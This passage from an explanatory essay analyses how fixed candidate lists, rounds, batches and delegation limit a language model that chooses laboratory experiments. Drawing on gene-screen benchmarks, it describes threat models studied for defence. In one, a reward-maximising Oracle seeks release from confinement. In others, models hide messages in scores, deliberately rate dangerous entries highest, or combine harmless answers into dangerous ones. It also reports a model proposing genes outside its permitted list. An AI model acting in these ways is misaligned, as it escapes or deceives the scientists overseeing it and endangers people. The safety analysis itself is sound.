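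Two details of the test probably favor the language models. The 20 screens date from after 2021, so a model released in 2026 may have been trained on the papers that reported them. Edwards and colleagues also excluded screens on which Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model in an earlier benchmark, had done very badly. Both details could inflate the scores that the models reached without true results, but they don't explain why true results helped.

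A much smaller model made better use of feedback. Edwards and colleagues trained a network with about 4.4 million parameters on 1,349 past screens, rewarding it for hits that it could find only by using the results. On its own it scored 4.83, about the same as the best language model. It started more slowly than Gemini but improved as results came in, while Gemini levelled off. When Gemini chose the first three batches and the small network chose the remaining seven, the score rose to 5.67. Together they found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes. The team has not yet tried this in a live laboratory.

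High scores don't always reflect knowledge of the specific experiment. A rule that picked the genes with the most hits in past screens scored 2.87, well above chance and above several methods built for the task. About 99% of the hits it found were essential genes. A laboratory could have predicted most of these without any model, and it may have little use for them as drug targets.

Outside gene screens, the evidence that language models learn usefully from results is weaker. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested ways of choosing protein variants across 36 datasets. Selection controlled by a language model had a recovery score of 0.377, compared with 0.380 to 0.384 for simple adaptive rules and 0.349 for random selection. Consulting the model repeatedly with new results had no detectable advantage over consulting it once.

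### What feedback does to agency

If a model ignores its results, five rounds of 128 picks amount to a single ranking of 640 genes. The model could have written out that ranking before the first experiment, and scientists could have removed any genes they objected to. A model that adapts to its results is harder to review because its fifth batch depends on the results of the first four. It can also follow up a result over several rounds, which a fixed ranking can't do. Two systems with the same list and number of tests can therefore differ in effective agency.

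The hit counts of Gupta and colleagues don't quite prove that Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from a fixed ranking of genes, because a model could change its picks in response to results and still find the same number of hits. To rule this out, one would have to compare the genes chosen under true and scrambled feedback. Roohani and colleagues found some evidence that the results did affect the choices, since repeated runs picked more similar genes when the model could see the results. The evidence is stronger for Sonnet 4.6, which found slightly fewer hits with scrambled feedback than with none, as one would expect if it was following false leads.

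It would therefore be a mistake to treat a language model's failure to adapt to experimental results as a safety feature. That failure may not last, since Sonnet 4.6 came out only about five months after Sonnet 4.5, and Edwards and colleagues could train a small network to adapt well using data from past screens. A fixed ranking may also be harmful, because if training has biased a model towards certain genes, experimental results will not correct the bias.

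Wainrib and colleagues tested a version of their system with an explicit memory. Sonnet 4.6 kept a register of hypotheses, marked each as active, weakened or abandoned, and reread the register in the next round. Bengio and colleagues want to keep this sort of memory between queries out of a predictor. The version also gave the model more detail about each gene's effects. Together, the two changes raised the average only from 29.3 hits to 31.4, so a laboratory would lose little on this task by leaving them out.

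Sonnet 4.5's prompt listed the available genes, but nearly half of its proposals were not on the list. This did no harm because the experiment was a replay and the program rejected any name outside the library. In a laboratory that ordered whatever the model named, the list would not have restricted the experiments. Gupta and colleagues recommend restricting the candidates at the start and having scientists screen the proposals, because an attacker might induce an agent to suggest a catastrophic experiment. The restriction works only if ordinary code in the selector checks each choice against the list before anyone runs the experiment.

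## How the length of the list limits a single choice

When ordinary code rejects every choice that is not on the list, the length of the list limits how much information one choice can carry. A choice between two experiments carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A choice from N experiments carries at most log₂ N bits. That is 3.3 bits for a list of 10, 4.3 bits for the bacteria laboratory's 20 protocols and 14.1 bits for a library of 18,000 genes. An often-quoted estimate puts the number of possible small molecules at 10^60, and a model that could name any one of them could convey about 199 bits.

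The length of the list sets the maximum information a pick can carry, however good the selector is. A pick usually carries less, because people can partly predict it. If the scientists are 90% sure that the selector will return experiment 7 and think the other nineteen equally likely, they learn only about 0.9 bits from the pick on average.

### Picks, rankings and scores

The form of the output can matter more than the length of the list. Ten experiments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a full ranking can carry 21.8 bits, more than six times as much as the choice of one experiment. If the scientists see a score for each of the ten, rounded to a whole percentage, the scores can carry up to 67 bits. Ten unrounded scores, each stored as a 32-bit number, can carry up to 320 bits, which is more than the choice of one molecule out of 10^60.

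Like a model's explanations, these extra bits can influence the people who read them. A ranking may affect which entries the scientists keep next time, and unrounded scores have room for a hidden message to another program. A cautious laboratory could have the selector read the scores and pass on only the number of the winning entry, but its scientists could not then trace an odd choice back to the probabilities behind it. Rounding the scores is a reasonable compromise, since a difference in the third decimal place is often smaller than the estimation error.

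### The best of a longer list

The length of the list also limits how good the chosen experiment is likely to be, which a count of bits doesn't measure. Suppose that each experiment's worth is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores are exact. The best of 10 experiments is then worth 1.54 on average, the best of 100 is worth 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is worth 3.24. Going from 10 to 100 entries adds 0.97, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

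The gains keep shrinking as the list grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing these averages, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln N), which rises by only 41% when the length of the list is squared. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which holds for lists of up to 100 million. The result is about 4.0 for 18,000 genes and 5.7 for 100 million molecules.

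The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and the length of a real list may matter less or more than it implies. When there are two theories, an experiment's expected information gain is at most one bit, so lengthening a list that already contains a near-perfect experiment adds almost nothing. Length matters much more if most experiments are useless and a rare one settles the question. If one experiment in a thousand is decisive, a list of 20 has a 2% chance of containing one and a list of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

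When a list is too long for the model to score in full, its length hardly matters. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) simulated a chooser that searched a million options in random order until it found one that was good enough. The stricter its standard, the more options it had to inspect. Inspecting more options improved its choice, but with diminishing returns. The total number of options made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad stayed the same. A program that scores 100 million molecules drawn at random from 10^60 is therefore in much the same position as one with a list of only 100 million. A model that composes promising molecules directly can do better, because its candidates are not random draws.

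### How far selection moves the laboratory

Researchers who work on language models have a related measure of selection strength. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question, and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the kept answers depart from the model's ordinary ones. To calculate it, one takes the ratio between how often selection yields an answer and how often the model would give that answer without selection, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over the kept answers. Many papers used the formula

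divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The same arithmetic applies to a candidate list if its entries are independent draws from all the experiments its writers might have listed. For 20 entries, the formula gives 2.05 in natural units, or 2.95 bits. This is less than the 4.3 bits needed to specify which entry was picked, and the difference approaches 1.44 bits as the list gets longer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, assuming a finite number of possible answers and no ties in the scores. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is accurate when repeated draws are unlikely. For 20 protocols drawn from a million equally likely ones, the error is at most 0.00076. But if the model has only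 two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds one bit, although the formula grows without limit as N increases. A laboratory whose scientists keep writing the same few protocols therefore gets much less selection from a long list than the formula suggests. The paper also shows that the best of N beats a fresh, unselected draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 95% for a list of 20 and 99.9% for a list of 1,000.

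The formula depends only on N, so the bound is the same whether the selector seeks information, a high yield or damage. A similar bound limits how often the selector can pick any particular kind of experiment. If one draw in 10,000 is of that kind, the best of 20 draws can be of that kind at most 20 times in 10,000, because the selector can pick only what is on the list. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the top-scoring options, rely on a similar bound.

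### The optimizer's curse

The figures for the best of N assumed exact scores, but a real predictor makes errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always takes the highest-scoring option should expect to be disappointed, even if each score is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best one, and its true value is no higher. Its score therefore exceeds its value by at least as much as the truly best option's score exceeds its own value, and that second excess averages zero.

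If three options are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score overstates its option's true value by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average overstatement is 1.54. It is smaller when the options differ in value, because the top-scoring option is then more often the best one. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the top-scoring option is the best 73% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average overstatement in that case as 0.54, replacing the figure of 0.22 published the year before, which resulted from a programming error.

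The scores on a typical candidate list reflect both real differences between experiments and scoring errors. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Errors account for half the variation in the scores, so on average they also account for half of the highest score, and the chosen experiment's real value averages only 1.77. The table gives averages for three list lengths.

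| Entries | Maximum bits in one pick | Value of the best entry | Top score, with errors | True value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A longer list still improves the choice, but it also widens the gap between the chosen entry's score and its true value. A laboratory with 100 entries would gain more by removing the scoring errors, which would raise the value of its choice to 2.51, than by lengthening the list to 1,000, which would raise it to 2.29. As long as any scoring error remains, a longer list also makes the top scorer less likely to be the best entry.

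This kind of damage comes from errors that differ between entries, such as a mistaken belief about one reagent. If the predictor overrates all twenty protocols by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler expected the errors in a real analysis to be partly shared in this way, which makes the disappointment smaller.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior estimate. In the example with equal variation, this halves every score, so the laboratory expects 1.77 from its choice instead of 3.55 but still chooses the same experiment. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose that true values average 0 with a variance of 1. A score of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, so the laboratory chooses the experiment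 with the lower original score. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that also shrinks estimates from different experiments by different amounts. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions, and a laboratory trying a new kind of experiment may have little to base them on.

The curse also applies if the errors come from a hidden bias towards experiments with a certain side effect. In the example with equal variation, the top-scoring experiment of 100 is then 1.77 standard deviations above average both in scientific value and in whatever the bias favours. A longer list raises both equally. Shrinking the scores does not remove the bias, because it halves both components.

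### What measures of agency add

Bengio and colleagues treat affordances and goal-directedness as matters of degree, and other researchers have proposed ways to measure them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a given goal, one builds a model of the system for each level of success, which achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure is the average log-probability that the most accurate of these models assigns to the system's decisions, minus the average log-probability under a uniformly random guess.

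In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards it scores ln 2 nats, or exactly one bit.

The measure's upper bound is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. For one pick from N experiments, the bound is log₂ N bits, which is also the information in the pick. A perfect prediction has a log-probability of zero and a random guess has one of −log₂ N, so a prediction can improve on a random guess by at most log₂ N bits. A system reaches the bound if it always takes the single best action for the goal, or always takes the single worst. If 10 of the 20 protocols serve a goal equally well, a system that picks among those 10 at random scores one bit out of a possible 4.3. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same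 effect in a simulated grid world, where the measured goal-directedness of optimal behaviour fell as the target area grew.

A selector that always returns the highest-scoring of twenty protocols can reach 4.3 bits on a measure of goal-directedness, even if the predictor behind it has no goals. Any rule that always gives the same answer can reach this score if one tries enough possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards the effects of a system's actions rather than towards the actions themselves. But that measure will be misleadingly low if the system pursues an effect that nobody thought to include.

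Empowerment is a measure of affordances. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. Actions that have the same effect on the sensors count as one, so empowerment can be much lower than the number of actions suggests. If the bacteria laboratory records only whether the cells live or die, the empowerment from its 20 protocols is at most one bit. Random variation lowers the figure further. With only two protocols, one that kills the bacteria with probability 0.9 and one that kills them with probability 0.1, the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

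This refinement is useful for a list with many near-duplicates. Fifty versions of one assay, each with a slightly different incubation time, add 50 entries but hardly any control. However, empowerment includes only effects that sensors detect, which is a serious weakness for judging safety. If a protocol washes resistant bacteria down the drain and no instrument monitors the drain, the empowerment measure excludes that effect.

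Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to measure an agent's power by how well it could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position. Suppose that each entry's value for any given goal is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of N entries then has an average value of N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for a single entry, 0.95 for 20 and 0.999 for 1,000. By this measure, lengthening a list of 20 adds little power. But this result depends on setting the maximum value at 1 in advance, and the outcomes that a laboratory most wants to exclude may lie far beyond anything on its list.

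Turner also proves that, in a range of simplified environments, keeping one's options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. He extends the result from perfect optimisers to a wide range of other decision procedures. These results matter little for a single pick from a fixed list, because no further choice follows it. They become relevant once an early experiment can affect which experiments are possible later.

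### Why bits do not measure stakes

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the values in a goal by a constant leaves their measure unchanged, a property they wanted because the units used to express a goal are arbitrary. It also means that a system can score one bit whether it is choosing between two harmless dyes or between a harmless dye and the release of a pathogen. Counting options and measuring empowerment also fail to reflect the stakes of a choice. Klyubin and colleagues themselves remark that a single wrong action can be disastrous.

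To judge the danger of a list, one has to ask what is on it. Suppose that each entry is independently dangerous with probability 1 in 10,000. The probability that a list of N entries contains at least one dangerous experiment is

1 − 0.9999^N.

The probability that a list contains something dangerous is 0.2% for 20 entries, 6% for a grid of 625 combinations, and about 83% for 18,000 entries. A pick from 18,000 entries carries only about three times as many bits as a pick from 20, but the longer list is roughly 400 times as likely to contain something dangerous. Doubling a short list adds one bit to the pick and nearly doubles this probability.

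The risk from a dangerous entry on the list depends on the selector. The table shows how likely each of three kinds of selector is to pick a dangerous entry in a single choice. In the middle row, scores follow a bell curve, and dangerous entries score one standard deviation higher on average than harmless ones.

| How the selector treats danger | 20 entries | 18,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have no connection with danger | 0.01% | 0.01% |
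| Dangerous entries tend to score higher | about 0.05% | between 0.3% and 0.4% |
| It always picks a dangerous entry if there is one | 0.2% | 83% |

If the scores have no connection with danger, the length of the list makes no difference to a single choice, since the selector is in effect drawing an entry at random. Length matters when the scores favour dangerous entries. This might happen by accident, since an information score can favour extreme conditions. In the worst case, a model recognises the dangerous entry and deliberately rates it highest. Even then, the short list keeps the risk at 0.2%, so it protects the laboratory however the selector scores the entries. The long list gives hardly any protection against such a selector, so the laboratory has to rely on the selector not to favour dangerous entries.

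These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. In a gene library, every entry uses the same procedure, and the danger may lie in the procedure itself, for instance the virus that carries the genetic material into the cells. In that case, either every entry is dangerous or none is, and shortening the list from 18,000 genes to 20 would not help. In a grid, the danger may lie mostly in extreme combinations, so removing one corner may make the list much safer without shortening it much.

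The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the rate can vary between lists. If scientists who review 20 protocols catch 90% of the dangerous entries, the probability that at least one remains falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. Catching the same share in a list of 18,000 would still leave a 16% chance that at least one remains. A short list can also be more dangerous than a long one. Twenty protocols for modifying a dangerous virus offer only 4.3 bits of choice, but any of them might cause a disaster.

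## How repeated and batched choices enlarge a short list

Laboratories usually use a candidate list more than once. If a selector picks one of ten experiments in each of ten rounds, and can repeat its choices, there are 10^10 (ten billion) possible research programmes, even though reviewers approved only ten experiments. Forbidding repeats would cut the total to 3,628,800, but there are often good scientific reasons to repeat an experiment.

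### Sequences and plans

The system can also let each choice depend on the results so far. Suppose it makes ten choices from a list of ten experiments, and every experiment comes out either positive or negative. The plan needs one first choice, a second choice for each of two possible results, a third for each of four histories, and so on up to a tenth for each of 512 histories, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, note that one can draw any such plan as a decision tree. A plan names one of the ten experiments at every decision point, so there are 10^1023 plans. Any single run follows one path through the tree and makes ten choices, which carry at most 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits.

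The 33 bits limit what a run can do, because every run carries out one of the ten billion sequences. If all of those sequences are safe, every plan is safe. The number of plans matters for testing, because two plans can match along the path a run follows and differ everywhere else. Suppose a plan leads to a harmful experiment in the last round after only one of the 512 histories. If all the histories are equally likely, a hundred trial runs would miss that experiment about 82% of the time.

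A transparent selector makes this much easier. If it always picks the entry with the highest expected information gain, and the predictor always gives the same answer to the same query, they will follow one of the 10^1023 plans. Scientists can work out which one before the first experiment by feeding in made-up results. With two theories and ten experiments, they need 20 probabilities at each decision point, or at most 20,460 queries in total. Since the first nine results determine all ten choices, at most 512 sequences can occur, and a program can search them for worrying combinations. The forecast no longer holds if someone adds a theory or replaces the model halfway through.

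### Batches

The choice of one gene from a library of 18,000 carries 14.1 bits, but the choice of a batch of 128 carries about 1,093, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible batches when order doesn't matter. That is enough to encode about 137 characters of plain text. The five batches that BioDiscoveryAgent chose in each gene screen could carry about 5,450 bits. Batches also enlarge short lists. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the bacteria laboratory's 20 protocols, so a batch of five carries 13.9 bits, almost as much as one gene from the library.

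Nobody can write out a complete adaptive plan for large batches. If each of 128 genes may or may not be a hit, the first batch has about 3 × 10^38 possible patterns of results, and the plan must specify a second batch for each. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, calculate that the number of steps needed to find the best plan by brute force grows as (2n)^(bt), where n is the number of candidates, b is the batch size and t is the number of rounds remaining. Real systems therefore rely on approximations, and reviewers can't lay out the whole plan in advance, as they could for ten yes-or-no experiments.

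These bits matter less for safety when the entries in a batch can't affect one another, as in a gene screen, where each entry is a separate test. They matter more when the entries all go into one vessel, because the batch is then a recipe.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The low-bandwidth Oracle is the closest theoretical precedent for the fixed-list design. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model a question-answering system as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises a reward. They suppose that at least one possible output would lead people to release the agent from confinement, and that it would always choose this output because release would bring it the maximum reward. They therefore restrict it to a list of permitted answers, from which the designers have removed anything that might lead to its release. The most extreme list contains only "yes" and "no".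 For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the Oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. An Oracle that also tried to maximize later rewards might give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release.

The list and the reward function together define the question. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company finishes in place r, the reward is

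R = (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

People read the answer before anyone knows whether it was right, so the answer can affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. To define this, they add a blank answer to the list and require that

argmax E(R(o) | the Oracle gives the blank answer) = argmax E(R(o)),

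where o ranges over the list. In words, the answer that would be best if the Oracle stayed silent must still be best when it speaks. Suppose that project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.4 if the Oracle said nothing. If being named attracts staff and adds 0.2 to either project's chances, A remains the best answer. If it adds 0.1 to A's chances and 0.3 to B's, the Oracle does better by naming B, with a probability of 0.7 against 0.6. Bacteria respond to a drug in the same way whatever a model has recommended, but the condition can still fail in a laboratory if the staff take more care over the recommended experiment.

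If a funder pays for only one research project from a list, the choice is hard to judge even afterwards because there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project chosen at random, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice did. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a public call for questions to ask an Oracle, gives a simpler version in which the Oracle earns a reward if judges prefer its team to the random one after a year. If the judges rank projects reliably, the project ranked r-th beats a random other project with probability (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), the same expression as in the stock example. Funding one extra project therefore gives the same average reward as funding and ranking the whole list, although a single comparison provides little information.

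According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), one of the two joint winners for low-bandwidth Oracles used the same kind of comparison. The Oracle picks one line of criticism of a plan from a list, and researchers spend equal time on that line and a random one. Another entry in *Contest* applied the idea to experiments. The Oracle ranks a million of them, a program draws three at random, and staff run all three without knowing the Oracle's ranking, so that they can't favour the experiment it recommended. The Oracle earns its reward only if an expert panel's ranking of the three is consistent with its own.

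The laboratory can check a predictor's forecast for any experiment it runs, so it doesn't need a random experiment for comparison. An occasional random choice would still be useful because it could reveal that the predictor had wrongly dismissed an entry. But if half the experiments are random, half the budget goes to entries that the selector would have passed over.

### Safe items and unsafe combinations

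Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a pair of answers, a member of L × L, can be unsafe even if every answer in L is safe. Suppose designers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might use two Oracles and ask each for half of the answer. Each Oracle can send only 32 messages, and the designers could check all 64, but the two halves can combine in 1,024 ways.

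They argue that the arrangement is safe if people can verify the first half by itself, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before running the second. If nobody can judge the first half until the second half arrives, each Oracle could supply part of a dangerous message, and both would gain when people read the whole message.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a beneficial use of the same structure. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two systems each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each system is built to have little effect on the world if the other is switched off, and one coordinate alone does have little effect. With both coordinates, the laser deflects the asteroid. The paper also warns that a series of low-impact systems could have a large combined impact.

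A dangerous combination of experiments can arise without collusion. Suppose that three of the ten entries each change one property of a material, and that the material is hazardous only after all three changes. If every round starts from fresh stock, the hazardous material never appears. If each round works on the product of the previous one, it can appear in any sequence that contains all three entries. About a quarter of the 10^10 possible ten-round sequences contain them, so a selector that picked at random would have about a 25% chance of making the hazardous material. If the changes had to come in one particular order, the chance would still be 7%.

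Fresh stock doesn't stop the same thing from happening with knowledge. Three results may each be harmless to publish, yet together let a reader work out how to make something dangerous.

Batches can create the hazard in a single step. One entry in *Contest* would let an Oracle choose up to seven substances from a long list, with a percentage for each, and reward it according to the auction price of the patent on the resulting material. Even ignoring the percentages, a list of 100 substances allows about 17 billion such selections. Someone pointed out in reply that the Oracle could earn a high reward by inventing something obviously dangerous, since governments would bid to keep it from one another.

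### Resolving each choice first

To settle each choice before making the next, a laboratory must finish the experiment, record the result and grade the forecast before the selector runs again. This removes the motive for collusion, but it doesn't prevent accidents like the one with the three changes. It also slows down a laboratory that would normally overlap its experiments. If cultures need a month to grow, such a laboratory can run only twelve experiments a year.

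More seriously, the selector must judge each experiment by its immediate information gain. Suppose one entry adds a marker to the cells and gains no information by itself. A second entry settles the question, gaining 1 bit, but only if the marker is present. Every other entry gains 0.1 bits. A selector that looks only one round ahead never adds the marker, and after two rounds it has gained about 0.2 bits instead of 1. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that a policy with a shorter horizon can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks further ahead. In tests on drug and materials data, their own far-sighted method usually found more of the desired compounds than short-sighted methods did.

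Short-sighted choice does less harm when experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that an entry's expected benefit never rises as results come in. Esfandiari and colleagues note that always taking the best next step then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan would. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that a standard one-step rule that is nearly optimal with exact results can perform very badly with noisy ones. They also devised a different one-step rule that copes with noise.

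The marker breaks the assumption of diminishing returns because it makes another entry more valuable. In a dangerous combination, one entry similarly makes another more harmful. A rule that prevents all links between rounds therefore removes useful links as well as dangerous ones.

There is still a good safety argument for short-sighted scoring. Turner's results on keeping options open suggest that a far-sighted selector would tend to favour experiments that widen its later choices, whatever its goal. A selector that looks only one round ahead has no reason to favour them on that basis. *MONA* (2025) offers a compromise for training agents. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the marker example, scientists could give the first entry extra credit because they foresee the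 second. They would still give no extra credit to a preparatory step whose later use only the model could predict.

### A fresh model for every query

Starting a new copy of the model for each query stops it from carrying private notes from one round to the next. The copies can still work towards the same end if they have the same goal. A commenter on *Contest* described one system that values its copies' rewards as much as its own, and another that values only its own. The two would be hard to tell apart by testing them on the training data. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one particular problem.

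If each query includes the laboratory's records, each choice can still depend on the results of earlier rounds. The laboratory could instead pass on only the current posterior. With two theories and probabilities rounded to whole percentages, the selector can receive 101 different inputs. If its rule stays the same from round to round, it has at most 10^101 plans, compared with 10^1023 for a system that receives every result. But the posterior omits evidence that both theories are wrong. The input "50% pumps, 50% enzyme" could be the same whether the laboratory had run no experiments or a hundred that neither theory explained.

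Discarding the model's notes while keeping the results should hurt performance much less, since Sonnet 4.6 gained little from its register of hypotheses in the Owkin tests.

### A cap on rounds

The table shows how quickly the possibilities grow for the ten-entry list. The last column gives the share of sequences that contain all three entries that are hazardous together.

| Rounds | Sequences | Most bits in one run | Decision points | Plans | Contain all three |
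|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.6 | 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 7 | 10^7 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 31 | 10^31 | 4% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 33.2 | 1,023 | 10^1023 | 25% |

A cap of two rounds rules out any hazard that takes three steps, whichever experiments the model chooses. The laboratory can still run ten experiments in two batches of five different entries. If it keeps the experiments within each batch separate, no material goes through more than two steps. One run then carries at most 16 bits, and the number of plans falls to about 10^79. The cap has to apply to the material and the records, because otherwise a new project that starts from the old one's products would reset the count.

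For some problems, theory suggests that limiting the number of rounds, or batches, of trials does little harm. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs are unknown. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) reports that for T trials, on the order of log log T batches are enough to match the best guarantee possible with unlimited rounds. For a million trials, log₂ log₂ T is only 4.3, though the number of batches needed may be a constant multiple of that. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a similar threshold when the best option depends on the circumstances. A limit below the threshold clearly worsens performance, while one above it has almost no effect. In the search problems studied in *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (2026), the number of rounds needed grows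 even more slowly.

Scientific searches can need more rounds than that. Esfandiari and colleagues show that, under diminishing returns, choosing in batches over about log n × log k rounds nearly matches the guarantee for picking k of n candidates one at a time. They also show that no method can guarantee a constant fraction of the best result in fewer than about log n rounds. For ten picks from 20 protocols, log₂ n × log₂ k is about 14, while picking one at a time takes ten rounds, so the result does not reduce the number of rounds for a small laboratory.

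Jiang and colleagues construct a worse case, in which a branching trail of clues leads to a large group of hits and each result shows which branch to follow. A laboratory that tests one clue at a time needs seven tests to follow a seven-step trail, while one that must test everything at once needs 127. They prove that in such cases, choosing b items at a time can reduce the number of hits by a factor that grows at least as fast as b/log T, where T is the total number of tests.

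The gene screens suggest that the harm from a tight cap also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro should lose little, since it relied mostly on prior knowledge, but the small network that Edwards and colleagues trained would probably lose much more.

### Reviewing combinations

A short handwritten list has a large advantage here because people can review its combinations. Twenty protocols make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At five minutes per combination, reviewers could read all the pairs in about 16 hours and all the groups of three in 95. A library of 18,000 genes makes 162 million pairs, too many to review this way. Once reviewers have marked the dangerous combinations, ordinary code can refuse any pick that would complete one. The code has to compare each new pick with the record of earlier ones, so a guardrail that checks only the latest pick can't do this.

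Reviewers will miss some combinations, especially those involving four or more entries, and they will forbid others that were safe. If the only experiment that could settle a question requires a forbidden pair, the programme will not settle it. Scientists can instead review the actual combination just before each round, so a ten-round programme needs ten reviews. They can then consider earlier results, but the system has to wait for each review. Burger and colleagues' robot chemist averaged one experiment every 17 minutes, day and night. A laboratory like theirs could let the robot continue while it uses combinations that people have already approved, and stop it only when it picks a new one.

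## How control is divided between whoever writes the list and whoever chooses

A choice between two experiments provides at most one bit of information, whether a scientist or a model makes it. But whoever wrote the list has already excluded every other experiment, and the list's length doesn't show how much that narrowed the options. A laboratory's scientists can therefore have much more control when they write the list than when the model writes one of the same length.

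If scientists write the list and the model picks from it, this is *delegation*, in which a principal restricts the options of a better-informed agent (in economics, anyone who decides on another's behalf). If the model writes the list and the scientists pick, the model is the *agenda setter*. Economists and political scientists have studied both arrangements, usually with people in both roles.

### Restricting a better-informed agent

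The economist Bengt Holmström set out the delegation problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. In this problem, the best decision depends on circumstances that only the agent can observe, and the principal can't pay the agent for deciding well. She can only announce in advance which decisions she permits. The agent then takes the permitted decision it likes best, so she has to choose what to permit with the agent's preferences in mind.

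Suppose a model sets the dose of antibiotic for a culture. The most informative dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams, and only the model can tell what it is. Training has left the model preferring a dose 10 milligrams above the most informative one, and the laboratory's loss grows with the square of the error. The laboratory can limit this loss by capping the dose. The best cap equals the average of the most informative doses in the cases where the cap changes the model's choice. A cap of c changes the choice when the most informative dose is above c − 10, and those doses average (c − 10 + 100)/2. Setting this equal to c gives a cap of 90 milligrams. If the model preferred 20 milligrams too much, the best cap would be 80.

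Holmström's general result is that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. Economists now call this the ally principle. It holds when the permitted decisions form an unbroken range, as they do here. In some other cases the principal does better to forbid options in the middle of the range, and then a closer ally may deserve less freedom. Either way, the laboratory cannot work out the cap without knowing the size of the model's bias, which it does not know when the model's aims are unknown.

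In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a problem closer to a candidate list, in which the agent chooses among separate projects. The principal can check the project the agent picks but doesn't know which others were available. The original example was a competition regulator, who sees the one merger a firm proposes but not those it passed over. In the working-paper version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should forbid some that would benefit her. She should also require a larger benefit to herself from projects the agent especially likes, and under fairly mild conditions she should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

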